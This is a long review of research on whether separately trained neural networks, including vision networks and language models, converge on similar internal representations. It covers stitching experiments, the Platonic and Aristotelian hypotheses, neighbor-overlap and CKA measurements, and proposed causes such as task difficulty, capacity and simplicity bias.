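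The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the number of vectors from one model dropped from a million to 50,000, and to 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Dhimoila and colleagues, who used different training objectives, could not recover item-by-item matches on real data without paired examples, but pairing 1% of the data was enough. The common structure may still exist, since none of their objectives directly preserved the similarities among items, which was essential to vec2vec.

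### Models that predict what happens next

The training objective can also make networks more alike as they learn. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model had an already trained vision network, which stayed fixed, and a six-layer predictor that learned to forecast that network's features for the next frame. They tried seven vision networks in five simulated environments, with tasks such as navigating a maze and moving a rope. The vision networks were four sizes of DINOv2, which learned without labels; SigLIP, which learned from images with captions; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; and a ResNet.

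Each predictor was compared with a fixed reference, the fully trained predictor for the smallest DINOv2. Over ten passes through the training data, the predictors for SigLIP and MAE became more similar to the reference in most environments. The similarity between the vision networks does not fully explain this, because after one pass the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks, and by the tenth their similarity had often risen again. It did not rise steadily with further training, up to 50 passes.

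The ResNet's predictor stayed different from the others throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's design, since the other vision networks are all transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. But the ResNet model was much worse at planning, which could explain the difference too. It succeeded in 26% and 30% of attempts in two environments where the reference model succeeded in 90%.

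Li and colleagues stitched pairs of predictors together, using small trainable networks to connect the first three layers of one to the last three of the other. The combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts in the maze and 0% to 64% in a harder navigation task, where the two that began with MAE's layers almost never succeeded. The researchers suggest that MAE's predictor had not learned enough about this task. That may be part of the reason, but the MAE model succeeded more than half the time on its own.

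### Stitching networks that have little in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed between networks that rely on entirely different information. A successful stitch is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, even though the second network has to use what the first one provides. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits on backgrounds of random color, and another to recognize the background color whatever the digit. They stitched the front of the color network to the back of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own background color. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

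The color network might still have passed along some information about shape. To rule this out, the researchers used plain patches of color with no digit, and stitched the color network to one that had learned from gray digits. The digit network scored 99.0% on its own task, and the combination sorted the patches with 100% accuracy. The researchers then showed that even random noise could be sorted this way. They made ten random vectors, one for each digit, added noise to produce 6,000 variants of each, and fed these through a trained connecting layer into a digit network, again with 100% accuracy.

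This happens because the connecting layer learns from the correct answers, so it only has to move each cluster of inputs to a place where the second network gives the desired label. Success therefore shows that the first network keeps the classes apart, but not that it uses the same features as the second or places a 3 closer to an 8 than to a 1. Failure is not conclusive either, because the training may have missed a connection that would work.

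The early stitching results are therefore weaker evidence of similar representations than they first appear. This problem probably affects the world-model results less, because a predictor must forecast detailed features over several steps instead of sorting inputs into ten classes.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links similarity scores to stitching by deriving a limit on the error after stitching from how well the two systems' similarity tables match. Under its assumptions, close similarity guarantees that stitching can work, but the experiments with color and noise show that stitching can also work without close similarity. However, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two studies in which common similarity scores could overlook changes that strongly affected a network's accuracy, or react to changes that didn't affect it.

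A stricter form of stitching may help. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), the standard test lets too much pass because it does not check what each network ignores. A digit network that ignores color differs in an important way from one that relies on it, even if both give the same answers. But requiring the activations to match exactly at the join can be too strict, since later layers may not use all of them. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's normal activations in the layers after the join.

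### The same picture from different networks

Networks with identical outputs can also produce them in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each unit's activations across all positions also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds its output.

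A network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program randomly changed the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues took the same layout of units, gave it new random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but their units have different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units' patterns are disorderly and patchy, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

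The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights controlled a recognizable property, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the skull. The researchers call the trained network's organization a "fractured entangled representation", because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several mechanisms that interfere with one another. Rotating the space of activations did not reveal a hidden order, so the networks differ in more than which units carry which information.

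This is a real difference between networks with the same behavior, but it is limited evidence against convergence. One network was evolved and the other trained, and two networks trained in the usual way could both be fractured and still resemble each other. Each network also draws only one picture, whereas the trend in the 78 vision networks concerns competence on many tasks. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They note that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This result is suggestive, but it is very little evidence.

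The experiment identifies a limit of similarity scores such as neighbor overlap and CKA, which don't show what would happen if the weights changed, or whether one mechanism or several produced the activations.

### Which networks end up most alike?

Bangachev and colleagues used their 30 representations to examine which properties of two models predict how similar their representations are. They fit a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to all 435 pairs using 15 variables. These variables covered the type of data each model represents, along with the smaller and larger of the two models' values for size, depth, width, release year, amount of training text, and number of training images.

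Pairs of models were more similar when the less-trained of the two had seen more data and when the older of the two was more recent. Pairs of text representations were much more similar than average, while pairs that combined text with images were less similar. Plausibly, the weaker model in each pair limits the similarity. However, many of the variables rise together, and the largest model has only 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The result for text is more reliable because the figures for training images are inconsistent. They seem to count whole images for DINOv2 but small patches of images for other models.

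A second experiment by Bangachev and colleagues gives better evidence on the amount of training because it varies the inputs and keeps the models fixed. They ranked English words by frequency and measured neighbor overlap in groups of 500. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words, which they had presumably seen more often in training, than about rare ones. This pattern held among words of a single part of speech and among words that every model treats as one unit. It was somewhat weaker between two language models.

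Networks can end up alike without identical training data. A network trained on ImageNet could be stitched to one trained on Places-365, although both datasets consist of photographs. But the drop in vec2vec's accuracy on medical records suggests that a match found on familiar material may not extend to unfamiliar material. At least among vision networks, those that do well on many tasks also tend to be more alike, but they have usually had more or better training data, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of competence from that of data.

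## Do networks trained on images and networks trained on text converge?

A network trained only on images and one trained only on text can't process the same inputs, so researchers compare them using captioned images. The vision network processes each image, and the language model processes its caption. If the images of a fox and a cat lie close together in the vision network, researchers can check whether their captions also lie close together in the language model.

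In most of these tests, the two arrangements match much better than chance. Researchers disagree about how detailed the match is and whether it grows as networks improve. The dispute began with a 2024 paper and continued in four more papers in 2026. The four later papers all reuse the first paper's 1,024 pictures for at least some of their tests.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In their analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent that world.

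Earlier work gave some reason to expect convergence. Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear layer could connect a vision network to a language model well enough for the combination to caption images and answer questions about them. But this kind of connection can work even between networks that have little in common, so directly comparing which inputs each network places close together is a more informative test.

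Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision networks of several sizes and types, and ran the images' captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They averaged a layer's activations across each caption to get one vector. They then computed neighbor overlap with 10 neighbors for every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

Overlap between vision networks and language models rose roughly linearly with the language model's quality, measured by how well it predicted a sample of web text. Better vision networks also tended to match language models more closely. The highest scores came from CLIP, a vision network that learned from images paired with captions, and these scores fell after further training to name image categories. CLIP's scores are weak evidence that image and text networks converge on their own, since it had already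 learned from text. But the trend also held for DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

The highest overlap was only 0.16, so the networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured much higher overlaps, 0.48 to 0.68, between pairs of vision networks on a set of 1,000 pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

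One possible reason for the gap is that a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Text can also express things a picture can't easily convey, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for convergence, based on which things occur together, but it strictly holds only if pictures and text both preserve all the information about the world. Otherwise, the missing information limits how similar the representations can become. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the longer versions gave higher overlap.

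The trend also depended on how many neighbors they counted. With a version of CKA that includes only pairs of items that are close in both networks, the trend was clear for small neighborhoods and inconsistent for large ones. This was an early sign that the networks might place the same items close together without sharing an overall arrangement.

### The Aristotelian revision

Gröger and colleagues asked how much of the trend came from the size of the networks, since greater width and depth can both inflate scores such as CKA. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision networks (204 pairs) on the same 1,024 items. They then applied null calibration to every score and accounted for the search for the best layers.

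Calibration weakened the trend for measures that use all the distances. The correlation between CKA and language model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

The networks represented the same items as neighbors, but apparently not at the same distances. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives nearly all the weight to very close items, they found no similarity after calibration. They therefore proposed a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighborhoods. It is named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*. Two networks with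 identical distances between items would also have identical neighborhoods, but the reverse is not true, so Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation.

They found a similar pattern with video. Neighbor overlap between language models and video networks was higher for more capable language models, but only with the two largest of the four video networks. Calibrated CKA showed no such trend.

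These results concern the trend, and similarity can be high even when the trend is weak. When Koepke and colleagues gave language models much more detailed captions of the same 1,024 images, CKA reached 0.82 even after calibration. The original Wikipedia captions are so short and uneven that they lower the similarity even between different language models, so they also limit the similarity that can be measured between language and vision networks.

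### From a thousand items to 15 million

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, an item's nearest neighbor may not be very close. If the set contains just two pictures of cars, both networks may pair them because nothing else is similar. With a million pictures, the two networks might produce different but reasonable pairs. The vision network might pair a car with another photographed from the same angle, while the language model pairs its caption with one about the same model of car.

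Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items and looking for their nearest neighbors in two much larger sets. One had a million captioned images from Wikipedia, and the other had 15 million from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. They tried to remove duplicates from both. For their main pair of networks, DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters, the overlap between the two networks' 10 nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in the largest. With only the single nearest neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches that remained in the larger sets were near-duplicates they had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

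Overlap between two networks of the same kind changed much less as the set grew to a million. With one neighbor, it stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two language models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. So the difficulty of finding the same neighbor among so many candidates can't fully explain the drop in overlap between image and text networks. The drop also appeared with larger networks, with other model families, and when the researchers chose the best layers again for each set size.

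But overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbors along with the set, always counting the nearest 1% of items. That is about 10 neighbors in the original set and 150,000 in the largest. This suggests that the original experiment had measured agreement on broad groups of items. Similarly, in the million-item set, the link with language-model quality disappeared with 10 neighbors and returned with the nearest 1%.

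An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, since picking 10 neighbors at random from 15 million items would give an overlap of less than one in a million. In the original set, the score was about 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that this comparison is irrelevant, because two identical representations would agree at every level of detail. That seems right if the claim is that networks are converging on the same representation, but the comparison does support the weaker claim that they share some real structure.

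Koepke and colleagues also tested what happens when pictures and captions don't match one to one, since a picture can have many good captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When they added up to 12 generated images per caption, the overlap between the networks' 10 nearest neighbors fell from 0.119 to 0.012. But CKA and RSA hardly changed, so the shared structure remained. The added images for each caption had displaced one another as nearest neighbors. The researchers acknowledge that this drop reveals a limitation of the overlap measure and is not evidence that the networks differ.

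### How much do better captions help?

More detailed captions produced higher overlap than the original ones, but overlap still fell as the set grew, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues used one of Google's Gemini models to write the new captions for the million Wikipedia images, averaging 478 words each.

They then studied the effect of caption length more closely with ImageNet photographs. Gemini described each photograph at several lengths, from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. Similarity between vision networks and language models rose with length at first, as Huh and colleagues had found, but stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

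The remaining gap was much larger by some measures than by others. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and found that their similarity was 83–92% of that between two vision networks when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. The agreement was concentrated in the largest directions of variation, which dominate CKA. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with only the three largest directions in each network and 0.55 with all of them. Two vision networks or two language models continued to agree when the smaller directions were included, so these directions were not just noise. Vision networks seem to arrange the details in one consistent way and language models in another.

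Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share coarse categories but organize the fine details differently. This conclusion is complicated by one of their own results. When they ranked distances only among photographs of the same category, the similarity between image and text networks was 77–85% of the similarity between vision networks, compared with 51–58% for all photographs together. By this measure, image and text networks rank pairs of dogs of the same breed fairly similarly by how alike they are, but differ more in how they rank such pairs against pairs from the whole collection.

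The long captions may also be an imperfect test of whether information is missing. They contain only what Gemini described, and averaging hundreds of words into a single vector could blur the details that the extra words add. It would be useful to test whether a different way of turning a caption into a vector raises the limit.

### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that language models will become more similar to vision networks as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including 36 that were not in the original study. They returned to the original 1,024 images and 10 neighbors. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating the 19 original models' scores to their overlap with DINOv2. They used this line to predict the overlap of the newer models.

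The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. A negative value means the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap every time.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
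| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, models that outperformed the best of the original group were no more similar to DINOv2. To check whether this was because many newer models have had further training to follow instructions or reason, the researchers tested models with and without such training separately, using a somewhat different selection of models. This time, the trend did not hold for either group on any of the six benchmarks. Nor did it hold on any of them when the researchers replaced neighbor overlap with calibrated CKA or RSA, although CKA had shown little trend among the original models either.

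The plateau on reasoning benchmarks is not very surprising, because a model can get better at arithmetic without learning anything new about which things resemble each other. Text prediction is closer to the measure of quality that Huh and colleagues used, and on that measure the trend partly continued in the main test. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more capable language models will automatically become more similar to vision networks. But it used a fixed set of vision networks, four sizes of DINOv2, so it doesn't test what happens when both language models and vision networks improve.

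### Relations or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing neighbor overlap with CKA mixes up two differences. Neighbor overlap is local, while CKA covers the whole arrangement. Neighbor overlap also depends only on which items are near each other, while CKA depends on how far apart they are. Either difference might explain why calibration weakened the CKA trend.

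To separate the two, they used a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links. Some join close neighbors, and others join one group to another, such as animals to vehicles. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees.

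On the same 204 pairs of networks, this score behaved almost exactly like neighbor overlap. Both were above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with the language model's capability, and the rank correlation between them was 0.968. You et al. conclude that the convergence is not just local.

They then required the distances to match as well. They first put the two networks' distances on a common scale, and then gave each shared neighbor or link a weight:

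weight = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

Here τ sets the tolerance for differences in link length. At a τ of 0.1, a link whose length differs by about 10% between the networks counts for 37% of a perfect match. Neighbor overlap then fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At a τ of 0.01, where a 1% difference has the same effect, both fell to about 6%. The trend with capability also weakened for both measures as the tolerance became stricter.

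The fall in the scores is weak evidence by itself, because the formula guarantees it for any two networks that aren't nearly identical. The weakening of the trend is better evidence. It suggests that more capable networks increasingly agree on which items belong together, but that their agreement on the distances between items does not improve as much.

### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach conflicting conclusions partly because they apply different tests. Some tests are stronger than others, meaning that any two networks that pass the stronger test also pass the weaker one. The table lists what each test requires, with the most demanding at the top.

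| What the networks must agree on | Evidence for image and text networks |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common scale | Gröger and colleagues found that most of the CKA trend disappeared after calibration; Shi and colleagues dispute this |
| The order of all distances | Koepke and colleagues measured 51–58% of the similarity between vision networks |
| The links of the spanning tree | You and colleagues found overlap above chance in all 204 pairs, generally rising with capability |
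| The nearest 1% of items | Koepke and colleagues found stable overlap in larger sets |
| The nearest 10 of 15 million items | Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 0.008 |

Two networks that agree on all distances also agree on the order of those distances, and two that agree on the order pass all the tests below it. The last three tests do not imply one another, so a pair of networks can pass one and fail another. The strict form of the Platonic hypothesis requires agreement at the top of the table, while the original evidence for it comes from the nearest 1%.

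Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap at least partly to the larger set, which makes the comparison stricter. When they enlarged the set 64-fold, overlap between vision networks and language models fell to about 9% of its starting value. At the typical rates of decline, overlap between two vision networks would fall to about 42%, and overlap between two copies of a language model with different random starts would barely fall. These results support the central finding of Koepke and colleagues as much as they qualify it, because overlap falls much further between image and text networks than between networks of the same kind.

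The spanning trees add less evidence than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, so two networks that share nearest neighbors will automatically share much of their trees. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared between vision networks and language models. The remaining links, which join larger groups, matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but they found no clear evidence that this match grows with model size. The convergence that You and colleagues found across the whole arrangement could therefore be mostly local.

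Their objection to calibrating the best of many layer pairs also applies here, since that step alone might have removed the CKA trend. Besides LLaMA-1, calibration also reduced the correlation between model size and CKA for BLOOMZ, from 0.89 to −0.02, and for OpenLLaMA, from 0.88 to 0.18. The correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia, where the uncalibrated score rose much faster than the calibration threshold. When the researchers chose either the middle or the last layers in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

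This means we can't safely rule out convergence in the overall arrangement, but it doesn't show that convergence occurs. Each model family has only a few sizes, and the direction of some trends depends on whether researchers clip extreme activations first. Shi and colleagues describe the question as open.

Image and text networks match well on neighbors but poorly on distances. The mismatch arises because they differ in which items they represent as more alike, not just in how much they stretch the distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the best order-preserving curve from one network's distances to the other's. Beyond what a straight line could explain, the curve accounted for about 0.1% of the difference or less.

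### What the shared structure amounts to

All of these researchers accept that image and text networks share some broad structure, which is strong enough to be of some use. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to words using only the arrangement within each network, with no examples of which picture went with which word. On a standard set of images in ten categories, the method put 51.1% of the images in the right category, compared with 10% for guessing. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from small sets of categories and do not extend to realistic collections.

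The main disagreements are about fine detail and overall distances. On fine detail, the evidence favors Koepke and colleagues. In a large set, an item rarely has the same closest neighbors in an image network as in a text network, even when it often does in two networks of the same kind. It is much less certain whether overall distances become more similar as networks improve, because the answer changes with the layers, preprocessing and calibration method. The evidence that neighbor overlap grows with capability is strong for broad neighborhoods and the language models in the original study, but weaker for newer language models.

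Even a perfect match would not confirm the Platonic hypothesis, which proposes that networks find the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure exists but reject this interpretation. They point out that all the data comes from human activity on Earth. People choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so two networks could agree because both have learned what people pay attention to.

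## Why might different learners arrive at the same representation?

Separately trained networks can group many of the same items together, even when one has seen only images and the other only text, and neither was directly trained to match the other. Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for this: networks have to handle many tasks, larger networks can reach better solutions, and training favors simple solutions. They also describe a representation that networks might be converging on, in which the similarity between items depends on which ones occur together.

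### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The argument about tasks comes from neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, wanted to explain why networks trained to recognize objects come to resemble the visual system of primates. They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions than the easier one, and usually has fewer. They call this the contravariance principle.

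Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain gray background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Since primates are also good at recognizing objects in natural scenes, a network that manages the harder task is more likely to work as their brains do. Cao and Yamins compare this convergence to several unrelated lineages of animals evolving fins for swimming.

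Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations are good enough for 100 tasks than for any 10 of them, so general-purpose networks can differ in fewer ways. Many modern training objectives amount to a large number of tasks. Predicting the next word of a web page, for instance, may require grammar, geography or arithmetic, depending on the page.

Cao and Yamins acknowledge that their principle is a tautology, and they don't claim that any task has a unique solution. The important claim is that the remaining solutions resemble one another, but this doesn't follow from there being fewer of them. As *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) points out, a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones. Suppose ten networks solve an easy task, and nine have nearly the same representation while the tenth has a very different one. Two networks picked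 at random will differ substantially only 20% of the time. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine similar networks, the two that remain will differ substantially.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether harder tasks make networks more alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which can carry information over time because they feed their activations back into themselves. The four tasks included remembering the last signal on each of several channels and tracking position from speed and direction. The researchers made the tasks harder, for example by adding channels, and compared 50 networks with different random starts. On harder tasks, the networks' activity unfolded in more similar ways, although their weights became less similar. Their representations, compared with a variant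 of canonical correlation analysis, did not show the same pattern as their activity. The experiment supports the idea that harder tasks make networks compute in more similar ways, but it does not clearly show that they make networks arrange items more similarly.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested representations more directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They made images that combine a shape, a digit and a color, then trained pairs of networks on the same images but varied what each network had to name. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In another, both learned to name all three attributes. The more attributes both networks had to name, the more similar their representations were, as measured by CKA, so a network's task affects its representation even when the images stay the same.

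However, the tasks also became harder as they became more alike, going from 8 or 10 categories to 800, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Distinguishing 800 categories probably also spreads the activations over more directions, which would raise the CKA expected by chance. In separate tests, Li and colleagues found that CKA usually rose when two networks shared more of their training data. This could explain part of the similarity among large language models, many of which learn from overlapping sets of web pages.

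The argument from tasks is weakest for specialized networks. A network that only has to keep a car in its lane might rely on the painted lines and ignore almost everything else. Huh and colleagues accept that narrow systems may use such shortcuts and never converge.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the contravariance principle for networks without redundant units, and they point out that the principle concerns two solutions to the same task. The Platonic hypothesis, however, covers networks with different tasks, such as labeling images and predicting text. The contravariance argument extends to these networks only if both tasks require much of the same information about the world.

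### Larger networks can reach a shared optimum

A small network may be unable to represent the best solution to its task, so two small networks of different designs might learn different approximations of it. Two larger networks could both reach the best solution and therefore learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues call this the capacity hypothesis. This reasoning requires that the networks have enough data, that training finds the best solution, and that there is essentially only one. If the networks have different objectives, the same representation must also be best for both.

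The assumption of a single best solution is doubtful. A larger network can represent the best solution, but it can also produce the same outputs in many more ways. Cao and Yamins suggest that networks should be just large enough for their task, because limiting a network's size is another way to constrain its solution. By their reasoning, larger networks can differ more from one another, whereas the capacity hypothesis predicts that they will be more alike.

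Most of the evidence favors the capacity hypothesis. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike in their activity over time, their weights, and their performance on trials longer than those they had trained on. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger vision networks are also more alike. Those findings are less convincing where they depend on CKA, as in Kornblith and colleagues' work, because CKA tends to rise with width anyway.

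Size alone can't produce this effect, since a larger network usually has more solutions available. Something about training must make some of those solutions much more likely than others.

### Training favors simple solutions

Huh and colleagues suggest that a bias toward simplicity leads different networks to the same representation, and they expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks. Some of it may come from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step of training. But networks also seem to favor simple solutions without such measures.

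Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested what happens when training works against this bias. In one task, a network received two noisy streams of numbers and a cue indicating which stream to add up. All 40 networks they trained in the usual way learned the same solution, despite different random starts. For each cue, the network's activity moved along a line in activation space, and its position on the line represented the running total.

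The researchers then trained another network on the same task, penalizing it if a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the new network's activity. The penalty did not apply to the part of the activity that directly determines the output, which any two successful networks must share. The new network still learned the task, but its activity oscillated instead of moving along a line of stable points. Across the three tasks in the study, alternative solutions like this one sometimes did better than the usual ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

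The first 40 networks therefore agreed because ordinary training led them all to the same solution, not because the task allowed only one. This is good evidence that training has a strong bias, and it weakens the argument that tasks force networks to agree, at least for tasks as simple as these. Harder tasks might not have several workable solutions.

This also matters for comparisons with the brain, which learns by a different procedure and may not have the same bias. Qian and Pehlevan note that recurrent networks trained on simple memory tasks hold information as steady activity, while recorded brain activity during memory tasks can change a great deal from moment to moment.

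Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that the training procedure can lead different networks to the same representation. They study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because these are simple enough to analyze completely. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error differ from one network to the next. But when two networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure, every layer of one matches every layer of the other up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

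The proof also suggests at least six ways the match can fail. According to *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which states the underlying theorem, weight decay leads to non-universal representations, whereas Huh and colleagues list it as a possible cause of convergence. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about practical networks from the theorem, because a single linear layer can compute anything a deep linear network can.

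A bias toward simplicity could lead networks to representations that are similar to one another but not to people's. For example, if background color is an easy clue to what a photograph shows, many networks may come to rely on it, even if people don't.

### Similarities that people build in

Networks might also be alike because of how people design them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Researchers also tend to keep designs that run well on existing chips. The networks available for comparison are therefore a small and fairly uniform sample of those that could exist.

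Ramidi and Scharp point to the human origin of the data and suggest that the shared structure might also come from the methods that turn data into vectors. The similarity is real under either explanation, and the human influence on the data could help networks become more human-like. But a learner with different sensors or purposes might learn a different representation. Training networks with deliberately unusual designs could show whether the competent ones still converge.

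### A representation based on what occurs together

The three pressures don't specify what the shared representation would look like. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for an idealized world of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. This one-to-one assumption lets the argument extend from images to text.

In this world, a contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some are real, meaning the two observations occurred close together in time, and others are random. The learner has to tell them apart using only the dot product of the two activation vectors. A higher dot product means the pair is more likely to be real.

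Let P(a, b) be the probability that a real pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be the probabilities of each on its own, and let p be the share of real pairs in the training data. The learner will see a and b as a real pair with probability p × P(a, b), and as a random pair with probability (1 − p) × P(a) × P(b). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the pair is real. In a common version of this task, the learner does best when its dot product equals the natural logarithm of those odds:

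f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

Here f(a) and f(b) are the activation vectors. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is the log of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. It is positive for things that tend to occur together, zero for unrelated things, and negative for things that tend to occur apart. The second term is the same for every pair, so the learner's dot products equal PMI plus a constant.

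Suppose the world has four equally likely events (a fox, a cat, a car and a truck), and animals tend to occur with animals and vehicles with vehicles. The table gives the values for each combination, where an event paired with itself counts as a pair from the same group.

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of occurring together | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Probability by chance (0.25 × 0.25) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
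| PMI | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| PMI plus 0.22 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A constant of 0.22 corresponds to five real pairs for every four random ones. With this constant, the learner needs only one number per event to produce the right dot products. It can assign +0.83 to the fox and the cat and −0.83 to the car and the truck, since 0.83 × 0.83 is 0.69 and 0.83 × −0.83 is −0.69. Without a constant, no set of vectors could reproduce the PMI values exactly.

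Each event has its own image and its own caption, so the probabilities in this calculation are the same for images and captions, and so are the best dot products. A learner trained only on images and one trained only on captions will therefore arrive at the same arrangement, except that one may have the plus and minus signs swapped.

The argument fails if two events have the same caption. Suppose the owner of the cat and the car captions both "my pride and joy". This caption occurs with the fox's caption with probability 0.125, and with the truck's caption equally often. Both rates are exactly what chance predicts, so its PMI with each caption is zero. The image learner still places the cat near the fox and away from the car, but the text learner has a single point for the cat and the car, which is no closer to the fox than to the truck.

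A shared caption does more harm for some events than for others. If the captions for the car and the truck both read "vehicle", the PMI values would stay the same, because nothing in this small world distinguishes a car from a truck. Real captions fall somewhere between this harmless case and one where sharing a caption changes the PMI values. More detailed captions merge fewer events, which may help explain why they made image and text networks more similar.

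### Does this explain real networks?

Bangachev and colleagues raise several objections to PMI as an explanation. Things may not occur together equally often in images and in text. For example, people who photograph a meal usually include the plate, but they may not mention it when writing about the meal. Many contrastive networks, including CLIP, also learn a scaling factor for their dot products during training, and this factor changes which representation is best.

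Another objection is that representations have too few dimensions for their dot products to match the PMI values. A typical representation has at most a few thousand numbers, while a table of PMI values for all the training data would cover billions of items. The dot products could match that table only if its structure were much simpler than its size suggests, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it is. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible if the world is smooth enough. They admit this condition is somewhat strict, but argue that networks could converge without an exact match.

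The most serious problem is that the derivation applies only to contrastive learners, while the language models in the original image and text experiments learned by predicting text. Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive models also learn which things occur together, but the derivation doesn't show this.

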